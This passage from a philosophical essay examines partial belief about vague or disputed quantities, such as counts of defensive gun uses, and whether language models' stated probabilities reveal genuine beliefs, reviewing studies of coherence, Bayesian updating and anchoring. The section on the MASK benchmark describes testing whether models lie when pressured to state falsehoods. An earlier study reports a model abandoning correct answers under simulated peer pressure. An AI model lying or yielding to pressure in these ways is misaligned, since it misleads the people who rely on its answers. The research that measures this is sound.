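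Stephen Schiffer thinks that borderline cases call for a different kind of partial belief, one that expresses ambivalence instead of uncertainty. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, illustrates this with Schiffer's example, in which Tom Cruise gains a gram of fat each time somebody plucks one of his hairs. At some point he is borderline fat and borderline bald. An observer who gives a credence of 0.6 to each of "he weighs more than 220 pounds" and "he has fewer than 7,000 hairs", and treats them as independent, should give only 0.36 to both together, because each guess adds a risk of error. But if she is inclined to degree 0.6 to call him fat and equally inclined to call him bald, it seems reasonable to be just as inclined to call him both. Schiffer proposes that in such cases a conjunction gets the lower of the two degrees, a disjunction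 the higher, and a negation 1 minus the original.

These rules give bad results for numbers. Suppose the criminologist believes "more than 300,000" to degree 0.6 and "more than one million" to degree 0.4. "Not more than 300,000" then gets 0.4, and so does "more than one million but not more than 300,000", which is impossible. MacFarlane raises a similar objection in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, using two men of slightly different heights. He still finds the distinction between ambivalence and uncertainty compelling, but thinks Schiffer has yet to find the right rules for it.

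Schiffer might not apply the rules to this case anyway. He discusses an invented word, "schmadult", which applies to everyone past a certain birthday in their early twenties, doesn't apply to anyone under 17, and is undefined for people in between. He suggests that we may believe, in the ordinary way, that it isn't true that a 19-year-old is a schmadult and isn't true that she isn't. Wright replies that someone can hold this belief and also feel ambivalent. The criminologist's problem is more like "schmadult" than like baldness, because she knows exactly where her definitions differ.

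According to epistemicism, she is just ignorant. On this view, the phrase "defensive gun use" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, so one of the three counts is correct and the other two are wrong. Field credits Timothy Williamson with a simple argument for this. Either there were more than one million defensive gun uses or there were not. If there were, it is a fact that there were, and if there were not, it is a fact that there were not. So there is a fact of the matter. Field accepts the first premise but rejects the step from a sentence to the stronger claim that what it says is determinately so.

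If epistemicism is right, an ill-defined quantity has a true value that nobody has measured, and ordinary credences can represent beliefs about it. If the criminologist thinks the three definitions are equally likely to be the correct one, her credence in "more than one million" is 1/3, and she should expect (0.1 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 3, or about 1.03 million, defensive gun uses. That expectation is reasonable if one definition is correct, just as 3.5 is the expected roll of a die. If none is, 1.03 million is only an average of the answers to three different questions, and it is above one million even though two of the three answers are below it.

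Field finds epistemicism unbelievable. He thinks there may be an unknowable fact about what happened deep inside a black hole, but not about whether a moderately wealthy man is rich. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, observes that even somebody who knew all the relevant facts would not want to answer yes or no when asked whether a glass two-thirds full is "pretty full". Epistemicists can reply that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. This reply is easier to accept for "full" than for a phrase that rival researchers have deliberately defined in incompatible ways.

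In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, J. Robert G. Williams (2014) considers how to act when a relevant fact is indeterminate. In his main example, a selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, will be Alpha. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays 100 dollars, which he would otherwise spend on a party. If Omega is Alpha, investing is worth 100 to him and refusing is worth 10. If Omega is someone else, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90. If Alpha had a 50 percent chance of survival, he should invest, because the expected value would be 0 for investing and −40 for refusing. But indeterminacy doesn't give him a probability of survival, so he has no way to weight the outcomes.

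Williams suggests that Alpha may take any option that is best on some precisification. Under a further rule, Alpha chooses at random, and the chance of each option equals the share of precisifications on which it is best. Williams applies the rules to speech by supposing that a speaker gains a point for affirming something true or denying something false, and loses a point for affirming something false or denying something true. The criminologist would then always affirm "more than 50,000". If her three definitions have equal weight, she would affirm "more than one million" a third of the time and deny it otherwise.

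Her answers would vary if someone wiped her memory and asked again, but within one conversation she would have to stick to her choice of definition. If she says yes to "more than one million", she commits herself to the broad definition and must also say yes to "more than two million", because no definition on her list gives a number between one and two million. Someone with a reasonable attitude to an ill-defined quantity can therefore give different answers on separate occasions, but not a yes and then a no to these two questions in the same conversation.

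### Imprecise credences

These rules are based on the view that each definition determines a credence for the criminologist, and that her attitude consists of all these credences together. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A person's lower credence in a claim is the smallest probability that any function in the set assigns it, and the upper credence is the largest (Mahtani 2019, *Imprecise Probabilities*).

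A reader who has studied the surveys but doesn't have the film might have a credence in "more than one million" of 0.01 on the narrow definition, 0.2 on the middle one and 0.9 on the broad one. Her credences in "more than 50,000" might be 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99. A single number for "more than one million" would hide that she thinks it almost certainly false on the narrow definition and very likely true on the broad one. The set of credences preserves this, and it also shows that she is confident of "more than 50,000" on all three definitions.

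Other people use imprecise credences when the quantity is definite but the evidence is poor. The blog post *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that when many considerations conflict, any exact way of weighing them would be arbitrary. It distinguishes having an imprecise credence from distrusting exact numbers. Someone who says "about a third" because 0.33 sounds too exact still has a best guess, while someone with an imprecise credence may not.

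Indeterminacy doesn't always make a credence imprecise. Our reader should give a credence of 0.5 to "the number of defensive gun uses was even", because she has no idea whether the number is even or odd on any definition, although it may well be even on some definitions and odd on others. Imprecision doesn't always come from the claim, either. Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* explores the idea that the word "credence" is itself vague, so there may be no exact fact about how confident someone is. Such a person would resemble Schwitzgebel's in-between believers, and the claim could as easily be about a count of unreported burglaries as about defensive gun uses.

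The main objection to imprecise credences is that they seem to permit foolish choices. Suppose Alpha invests his 100 dollars, and the broker then offers him 50 dollars to cancel the deal. On the precisification where Omega is someone else, Alpha should take the money, so the rule permits it. But he then loses 50 dollars overall, whoever Omega is. Williams replies that the rule should apply to whole courses of action, so once Alpha has invested, he can no longer appeal to a precisification on which investing was a mistake.

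Adam Elga objects that Alpha learns nothing between the two offers that could justify ruling anything out. Williams answers that Alpha can keep the same beliefs and separately record which precisifications he has not ruled out. This answer is more convincing when a definition is unsettled than when a fact is simply unknown. A legislator who counts defensive gun uses broadly when opposing one bill and narrowly when supporting another can fairly be accused of inconsistency, even if her evidence hasn't changed. There is still no agreed rule for such decisions. Williams surveyed rival approaches to moral indeterminacy in *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) and thought it too early to say which would succeed.

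### Suspending judgement and having no attitude

An imprecise credence can be so wide that it rules out nothing. If the functions in someone's set give "more than one million" every probability from 0 to 1, the set could describe either a person who has thought hard about the question and declined to answer it or a person who has never heard of defensive gun use, even though only the first has an attitude toward the question.

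Someone who suspends judgement considers a question and leaves it open, usually for a reason, and the reason affects what would end the suspension. A person who suspends judgement about unreported burglaries wants better data. The criminologist has all the data, and when someone presses her about "more than one million", she asks what they want to count. Her suspension can also be quite narrow, since she confidently affirms "more than 50,000" and rejects "more than five million".

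Someone with no attitude lacks this surrounding structure. If an interviewer insists on an answer, he may say yes, but he has no view about what would make that answer right, and he needn't respond in any particular way on learning that the interviewer counts only shots fired. A person in either state could say "I don't know". The two states differ in what the person says about related questions and in how the answers change when someone supplies a definition.

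The criminologist's imprecise belief and her suspended judgement can be the same state, since her set of credences contains both 0 and 1 and she endorses neither. But a person can have an imprecise belief without fully suspending judgement. Someone whose credences range from 0.6 to 0.9 leans towards yes, though not to any exact degree.

### Replacing the quantity with a defined stand-in

People who need a definite answer often choose a procedure that will produce one. Two people who want to bet on whether there were more than one million defensive gun uses can agree to settle the bet by the next estimate from the government's victimization survey. Each of them can then have an ordinary credence about the outcome, which the other can test by offering odds. But that credence is about the survey's estimate, not about how many defensive gun uses there were. Kleck and Gertz could be almost certain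 that the next estimate will be below 200,000, and bet heavily on it, while still thinking that the survey misses most of what they call defensive gun use.

The bettors have made two changes by choosing a definition, which determines which incidents count, and a survey, which brings in any errors its respondents and interviewers make. The original phrase can be made precise as "the number of incidents that meet the survey's definition", which nobody has observed, but not as "the number the survey will report", which describes a publication. A belief about the reported number is evidence of a belief about incidents only if the person also thinks the survey is accurate.

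Replacing a loose concept with an exact one, which Rudolf Carnap called explication, is a respectable scientific method. In *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Hájek mentions that one possible goal is to turn everyday concepts of probability into exact ones fit for theory. P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that a philosopher who does this has changed the subject. The objection is weaker when people say they want the exact concept for a particular purpose, as when Rencken and colleagues chose to study killings that law enforcement classes as justifiable.

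It is a mistake to treat the choice as a discovery. In Field's mathematical example, the usual axioms do not settle how many real numbers there are. Field thinks mathematicians may adopt any of a great many answers without risk of error, and may even use different answers for different applications. Convenience or elegance can be a good reason to adopt one, but neither is evidence that it is true. Similarly, an official who picks the broad definition because it suits a study of deterrence has a good reason to use 2.5 million in that study, but has not discovered that there were 2.5 million defensive gun uses.

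### What is left to believe

Even without choosing a definition, the criminologist can believe that the number of defensive gun uses lies between 50,000 and five million, because all three counts fall in that range. Such a range has to cover every admissible definition, so narrowing it takes agreement about definitions as well as better data.

A comparison can be determinately true even when the quantities compared have no single true value. Field notes that nobody before Newton distinguished mass from weight, so "heavier than" did not determinately stand for either. If a rock on the Moon had more mass but less weight than a rock on Earth, there was no fact about which was heavier in the sense people then had. But a rock with more of both was determinately heavier. In the same way, the criminologist can believe that defensive gun uses became rarer over a decade if all three counts fell, even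 though she can't say how many there were at the start. If the narrow count fell while the broad one rose, the trend is indeterminate, like the total.

She can also believe conditionals, such as "if showing the gun is enough, there were more than a million". Each conditional states a definition, so it is true or false in the ordinary way, and people who cannot agree on a total may agree on all the conditionals. For the same reason, she can believe claims about what a given survey would find, as long as nobody mistakes them for claims about the total.

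A figure given without a definition is harder to interpret. If someone says "about 100,000" after an hour's talk about the victimization survey, the remark can express an ordinary belief about the narrow count, because the context makes the definition clear. If neither the conversation nor the speaker's own thinking favours one definition over the others, only an epistemicist can say that the speaker has an ordinary belief about how many defensive gun uses there were.

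## Does agreement across ways of asking show that there is a belief?

If a model's answer is "about 400,000 defensive gun uses a year", we can also ask it how many there are per day, whether Americans use guns in defence more often than they suffer burglaries, and whether it would bet on a total above one million. If the answers are consistent, we might infer that one belief lies behind them. Psychologists have long used this kind of inference to study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or honesty, and they have worked out when it fails.

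### Why independent methods should agree

Any answer reflects both the thing a researcher wants to measure and the method of measuring it. Suppose method m gives the answer

a_im = b_i + e_im

about case i, where b_i is the thing of interest and e_im is the error that the method adds. If the errors of two methods are unrelated to each other and to b, then the covariance of their answers, which measures how far they rise and fall together from case to case, is

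Cov(a_i1, a_i2) = Var(b_i)

If the answers from two methods of asking rise and fall together, something real must be making both vary, unless the methods share part of their error. Shared error also makes the answers vary together, so agreement alone doesn't show whether it came from that error or from something real.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, drew two lessons from this problem. First, agreement counts for more when the methods differ more. Agreement between very similar methods shows only reliability, while agreement between very different ones is evidence of validity, meaning that the methods measure what they are supposed to. Second, measures of different things must not agree too closely. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy, honesty and other traits, and also took a word-association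 test of the same traits. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the test. The children had apparently formed a general impression of each classmate and rated every trait by it.

Asking a language model the same question thirty times tests its reliability. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that one model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as several other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8 percent. People also give way to a unanimous group, so this doesn't prove that the model had no beliefs, but thirty identical answers were evidently poor evidence of firm beliefs. Knowledge of related facts was a better sign of firmness. Under pressure from simulated peers, accuracy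 fell by 17.6 points on the questions whose related facts the model knew best, and by 28.8 points on those whose related facts it knew worst.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used methods that differ much more. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case involved an event that either was or was not so:

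- The model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey, and the event is that the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- The model reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players are trying to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the event is that a particular player is one.
- The model reads the materials of a social science experiment, and the event is that the average outcome is higher in condition A than in condition B.

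Each case came with 16 prompts. Three of them asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In one of these the model had to choose its own standard, and the remaining twelve came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. Another said that missing a sick patient was four times as costly as screening a healthy one. The last offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient was sick and lose one point otherwise. To someone whose credence is p, the bet is worth

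4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

which is positive when p is above 20 percent, so all three prompts call for the same choice. In general, a gain of r points corresponds to a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The probability that the model states varies randomly around z. Its chance of taking the action in decision prompt j, written a_j = 1, follows the equation

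logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). A computer fits α_j and β_j to the model's answers, with β_j always positive. The model is as likely as not to act when logit(z) equals −α_j/β_j. With invented values of 2.77 for α and 2 for β, that happens at z = 0.2, and the model would screen about 75 percent of the time at z = 0.3 and about 16 percent of the time at z = 0.1. A larger β makes the switch sharper.

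The equation is deliberately simple, because a flexible enough formula could produce any pattern of behaviour from one number, and a good fit would mean very little. As z rises, this equation requires the model to become more inclined to act, which is roughly what a belief should do. Wilder says in a blog post that the predictions have to come from treating the system as a more or less rational agent, since a system can be perfectly predictable and have no beliefs.

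To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder held back a fifth of the cases. They estimated z for each from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, counting only pairs in which the model's actual answers differ. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the less capable ones scored much lower. For the best models, predictions of decisions stayed accurate even for a kind of prompt or a domain that the researchers had left out when fitting the equation. Replacing z with a pair of numbers brought no detectable improvement.

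In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured by how far concordance exceeded 0.5. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. Asking for a probability is therefore nearly as good a way to find out what such a model thinks about a well-defined event as asking fifteen questions.

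The matched prompts show how closely a model's decisions follow its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, switched from one choice to the other near the instructed threshold, however the prompt described it. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the description, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder think that even these models may have degrees of belief, because the models' answers still rise and fall with a common z. But they think these beliefs may not take the form of probabilities.

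The study uses many methods but asks about only one event per case, and Campbell and Fiske would have wanted more than one. Suppose a model answers every question about a patient based on how ill the patient seems in general. Its answers would agree very well, but z would measure an overall impression, as the children's ratings of their classmates did. Asking about a second disease with different risk factors would help to distinguish that impression from a belief about the first disease.

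Fitting the equation requires only the model's answers, so someone could try the same method on an ill-defined quantity. Smolin and Wilder used the true outcomes only for a separate check on whether the decisions contained information about the truth that was not in z, and they found little in capable models. But all their cases had definite outcomes, and some of the prompts depend on that. If the event is "there were more than one million defensive gun uses", nobody can say who has won the bet until someone chooses a definition, and it is unclear what a false negative would be. The three versions of a decision then no longer call for the same choice.

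The national total is also only one case, and correlations require many. A researcher could ask about each state in each year instead, but a model that multiplied every state's population by the same arbitrary rate would rank the states consistently however it was asked. It would be better to ask about rates, so that differences in population don't produce the agreement.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

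Probability theory gives a stricter test of agreement, because it specifies how the answers to related questions must fit together. In the simplest case, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026) tested 480 such pairs in *Beyond Calibration*, all about items to which exactly one of three labels applied. A typical item consisted of two sentences, the first of which could support the second, contradict it or do neither. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the totals differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out, and 0.293 when the researchers took them from the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next token. Qwen therefore looked more than twice as incoherent by the second method as by the first, which is the kind of method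 effect that worried Campbell and Fiske.

Qwen's token scores for a claim and its negation usually added up to too little, and in 196 of the 480 pairs they favoured "no" for both. This need not be a mistake for an ill-defined quantity, because on Field's account someone who thinks a claim is indeterminate should have low credence in both the claim and its negation. That defence fails here, because every question stated that exactly one label applied.

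*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares the two on political questions. People often commit the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" to be more likely than A alone, and some judge it more likely than either A or B. GPT-5 sometimes made the first error but never the second, and its probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1.

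More demanding tests involve several steps. In one item from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often each source has been right before. The correct probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be

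0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate conversations and checked whether a model's direct answer matched the one its other answers implied. The average gap was under two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and larger for the other five.

Potash also reworded some questions to see whether the gaps persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, whereas Gemini's tended to stay on the same side of zero. GLM's pattern fits a model that has a consistent view and reports it noisily. Averaging several answers would recover that view, but it would not help with Gemini. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, so inconsistency can be a sign of error even when nobody knows the right answer.

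How well a model's answers agree depends heavily on whether it can see its earlier ones. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of future events, such as a film reaching a certain rating, and looked for Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept given her stated probabilities and that together guarantee her a loss. Someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, would pay $1.10 for two tickets that together can never return more than $1. When each question had its own conversation, the researchers could construct Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule. When all the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

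These models are older than Potash's, but there is another reason for the difference. Potash's prompts contained all the evidence, so a model that could calculate would reach consistent answers even when it started fresh each time. Questions about future films or the number of defensive gun uses require the model to supply its own estimate. A model that can see its earlier answers can stay consistent with any number, including one it has just made up. Psychologists call this pattern in people coherent arbitrariness. For a quantity with an agreed definition, consistency across separate conversations is therefore much better evidence of belief than consistency within one conversation.

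A coherent believer should also revise its probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires when it gets new evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how far models shifted between two hypotheses with the shift that the models' own probabilities implied. The correlation rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion weights. All the models shifted too little, generally less than half as far as the theorem required. These models had only been pretrained, and newer models do far better when they can work through a problem first. Filbry and colleagues found that models that did badly without reasoning gave almost exact answers to simple updating problems when they could reason. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, once it could run code, closely approximated answers that have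 no exact formula.

A system can be perfectly coherent without having any beliefs about the matter. A program that answers 1/3 whenever someone asks whether a given label applies, and 2/3 whenever someone asks whether it does not, will pass all of Li and colleagues' checks without reading any of the items.

A believer also doesn't have to be coherent. People who commit the conjunction fallacy still have beliefs about politics. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) likewise allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

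### A test that can return "no belief"

Most of these studies measure how well a model's answers agree and leave the reader to decide how much agreement is enough to show a belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had to set a threshold in *The MASK Benchmark* because they wanted to know when models lie, and a lie contradicts what the speaker believes.

The researchers first give the model a reason to say something false about a proposition, such as a request to write publicity for a client. Then they remove the pressure and ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For a yes-or-no proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, they also ask two indirect questions about related details. If the model's neutral answers conflict, or it doesn't know, they record that it has no belief and don't count anything it says under pressure as a lie.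 Larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

This procedure has the advantage that its result can be "no belief", since we would learn nothing from a test that every model passes. But it is less demanding for numbers. When the proposition is that the poverty rate "was" some figure, the model is asked only the three direct questions, which is closer to a test of reliability than of validity.

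Ren and colleagues avoided subjective or widely debated matters, but disputed definitions are hard to exclude completely. Their figure for poverty in 2020, 11.4 percent, is the official rate. The Census Bureau also publishes a supplemental measure, which counts tax credits and non-cash benefits as income and was 9.1 percent that year. A model that gave one figure the first time and the other the second could get the verdict "no belief", even if it knew both figures and what each measured. The problem would not arise with the claim "above 5 percent", which is true on either measure.

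### Agreement from a repeated figure

Suppose a researcher gets a model's estimate of defensive gun uses in five ways, and each estimate is close to 2.5 million. How strongly this agreement suggests that the model has a belief depends on how likely it would be if the model had no estimate of its own.

A model without a real estimate might guess each time, with each later guess having a one-in-five chance of landing near the first. The chance of all four later guesses doing so would be 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. If a model with a real estimate would give five matching answers 80 percent of the time, then agreement is 500 times as likely with a real estimate as with guessing (0.8 / 0.0016). A researcher who started at even odds should then be 99.8 percent confident that the model has a belief.

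But a model with no estimate might repeat the figure that appeared most often in its training data. If it did this 90 percent of the time, the chance of getting that figure five times would be 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The agreement would then favour belief by only 0.8 / 0.59, or about 1.4 to 1, and the undecided researcher should be about 58 percent confident. Campbell and Fiske quote the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who says historians can be reasonably sure of a past event when their sources are numerous, independent and in agreement. Five answers that all repeat Kleck and Gertz's estimate are not independent, because they come from the same source.

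Asking more varied questions does not necessarily help show that there is a belief. A model that starts from 2.5 million can derive that this is about 6,800 a day, that it exceeds one million, and that a bet on more than two million is a good one. It would do very well on a test like Smolin and Wilder's, where a single number has to account for all the answers.

Models also know the capital of France through repetition, so repetition does not rule out belief. But the agreement about 2.5 million may show only that the model believes this is the usual figure, which is a belief about what people have published. To find out whether it also has a belief about incidents, a researcher can apply Campbell and Fiske's other lesson and check whether the answers differ when the question changes. The table shows invented answers from two models, one that repeats a figure and one that makes estimates.

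| Model | Definition in the prompt | Yearly total | Daily number × 365 | Total implied by bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Broad | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Repeating | Narrow | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Estimating | Broad | 2.2 million | 2.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Estimating | Narrow | 90,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |

The repeating model is more consistent in each row, but its answers don't change with the definition. The estimating model is noisier, but its answers are about 25 times smaller under the narrow definition. Since a model might have memorised one published figure for each definition, the researcher should also try definitions with no published figure, such as incidents at home after dark in which the defender only mentioned having a gun. A model that has a belief about incidents should give a smaller number for these than for the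 broad total, and roughly the same number by each method.

### Disagreement from shifting definitions

Now suppose the researcher leaves out the definition, and the wording of each prompt suggests one. She asks the estimating model how many crime victims defend themselves with a gun, and it gives an estimate of 120,000. Then she asks how often Americans use a gun to scare somebody off, and it gives an estimate of 2.2 million. She meant both prompts to ask about the same quantity, but the second estimate is about 18 times the first.

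The same problem can arise with probabilities. Suppose the model gives "more than one million" a credence of 0.9 on the broad definition and 0.01 on the narrow one. If a prompt about scaring people off asks for the probability of more than one million, the model answers 0.9. If a prompt about crime victims asks for the probability of one million or fewer, it answers 0.99. The two answers add up to 1.89, which misses 1 by much more than the average miss that Li and colleagues found in any system. If one definition settled both bets, a bookmaker could sell them to the model for 1.89 dollars and never pay out more than one dollar. But if the broad definition settles the first bet and the narrow one settles the second, both can win. On either definition alone, the model's credences add up to 1.

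This explanation is easy to abuse, because an imaginative researcher could excuse any contradiction by finding a definition to fit each answer. She can guard against that by writing the definition into every prompt and asking again. If the answers now agree, shifting definitions caused the contradiction. If they still conflict, the model is inconsistent. Li and colleagues repeated the same definitions of the labels in every question, so shifting definitions do not explain the failures they found.

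When the prompt gives no definition, contradictions between separate conversations are weak evidence against belief, because Williams's rules let a reasonable speaker change definitions from one conversation to the next. A contradiction within one conversation is stronger evidence. If a model's answer is that there were more than one million defensive gun uses, and its next answer is 100,000, the model has either changed definitions without indicating it or has no settled view of the total under any definition.

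## Was the number held beforehand or made up when asked?

A model that answers "about 400,000" may have held an estimate of defensive gun uses before it was asked, or it may have made up the figure in response to the prompt. Survey researchers have faced the same uncertainty about people since the 1960s.

### Opinions that appear with the question

The political scientist Philip Converse used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reports that answers four years apart typically correlated as strongly as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have weakened the correlation.

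Converse proposed in 1964 that some people have a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else answers at random. An answer from someone with no prior opinion is a non-attitude. If s is the share of people with a fixed opinion, and the rest pick one of two sides by chance, then the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so only three people in ten would have had an opinion on a typical question. Under the theory, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been guessing, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. The data fitted this prediction almost perfectly on a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, but less well on the other questions.

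Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson reanalysed the same interviews in the 1970s and blamed the questions instead of the people. Someone with a stable view may waver between two answers if neither expresses it well. Smith thinks both camps distinguish too sharply between having an opinion and having none, because there are many degrees in between. He adds that Converse's description seems to cover people who first think about an issue during the interview and then answer sincerely. Still, Smith agrees that surveys hide much ignorance. In one 1978 survey, 4.7 percent of people answered "don't know" when asked how liberal or conservative they were, but 22.4 percent did when the interviewer offered it as an option.

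In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act". The researchers had invented the act, so nobody could have had an opinion about it beforehand, but about a third gave one. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The answers weren't necessarily random, since people could guess from the name what the act might do and judge it by how much they trusted the government.

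John Zaller and Stanley Feldman built a general theory on this possibility in 1992. They argued that most people hold a mix of considerations about an issue, many of them conflicting, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. In a 1987 survey, they asked some people what the issue brought to mind before they answered, and others afterwards. Many people mentioned considerations on both sides, and their answers were less stable. The theory also explains a 1948 experiment in which 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73 percent of those who had just answered a question about letting American reporters work in communist countries. Presumably that question had made them think about fairness. Zaller (2012) lists such "top-of-the-head attitudes" among the key ideas of his 1992 book.

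When a person forms an answer only after being asked, they may draw on a store of relevant material or on nothing at all. The researcher can learn much about the person from the answer only if it was based on such material.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In 2003 the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed that made-up answers can be very orderly. They presented 55 business students with six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, said whether she would pay that price for each product, and then stated the most she would pay. The students knew they might really have to buy. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly everyone in both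 groups offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the lesser wine.

The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. In another experiment, they mentioned a payment of either 10 or 50 cents, then asked people how much they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. The people who had heard 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average and the others about 40, but both groups wanted more for a longer noise. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment in 2014, they found that the amount mentioned had a much smaller effect, so the usual size of the effect is in doubt.

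The logic doesn't depend on the size. Suppose a person's price for product i is

v_i = k · r_i

where r_i reflects how good the product is compared with the others, and k is a general level that she picked up from an irrelevant number. Then v_i/v_j = r_i/r_j, so k cancels out of every comparison between products. A researcher could collect hundreds of consistent rankings and ratios without learning that k was arbitrary. A single hidden number of the kind that Smolin and Wilder fitted to models' answers could have the same origin.

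The daily rates and bets that a language model derives from "400,000 a year" are also not evidence that anything supports that figure. To find out whether anything does, a researcher has to try to get the model to change it.

### Measuring the pull of an anchor

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number, shown beforehand, on a later estimate. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced the usual measure in 1995. Researchers ask one group whether a quantity is higher or lower than some low number, ask another group the same about a high number, and then ask everyone for an estimate. The anchoring index is

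AI = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors for defensive gun uses are 100,000 and 2.1 million, and the corresponding median estimates are 300,000 and 1.3 million. The estimates differ by 1 million and the anchors by 2 million, so the index is 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do.

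*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual human anchoring index as about 0.4 to 0.6. Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 60 questions, usually asking each question 100 times after each anchor. The average index was 0.618 for a very small Llama model, 0.340 for GPT-4o and 0.278 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. These averages are probably somewhat too high because the researchers dropped the minus sign when estimates moved away from the anchors, so random variation could only push the average up.

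An average over many questions also mixes quantities that a model knows with quantities that it doesn't. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, separated the two by asking OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about general knowledge in half of the questions and about made-up commodities in the other half. Bose also varied whether the prompt announced a study of anchoring, and whether it described the model as agreeable, as sceptical or not at all. Each combination produced 150 to 160 usable results.

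For general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0.000 in all six combinations. For the invented quantities it was between 0.901 and 1.010, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose's benchmark for people is 0.49.

This large contrast doesn't show that the model is biased about invented quantities. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information in the prompt, so repeating it may have been the most reasonable response. The result also comes from one model and a single set of materials for each kind of quantity. The median also doesn't reflect the 3 to 4 percent of invented items for which the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. Most importantly, the experiment didn't test any quantities that the model had only partial knowledge of, and the number of defensive gun uses is probably such a quantity.

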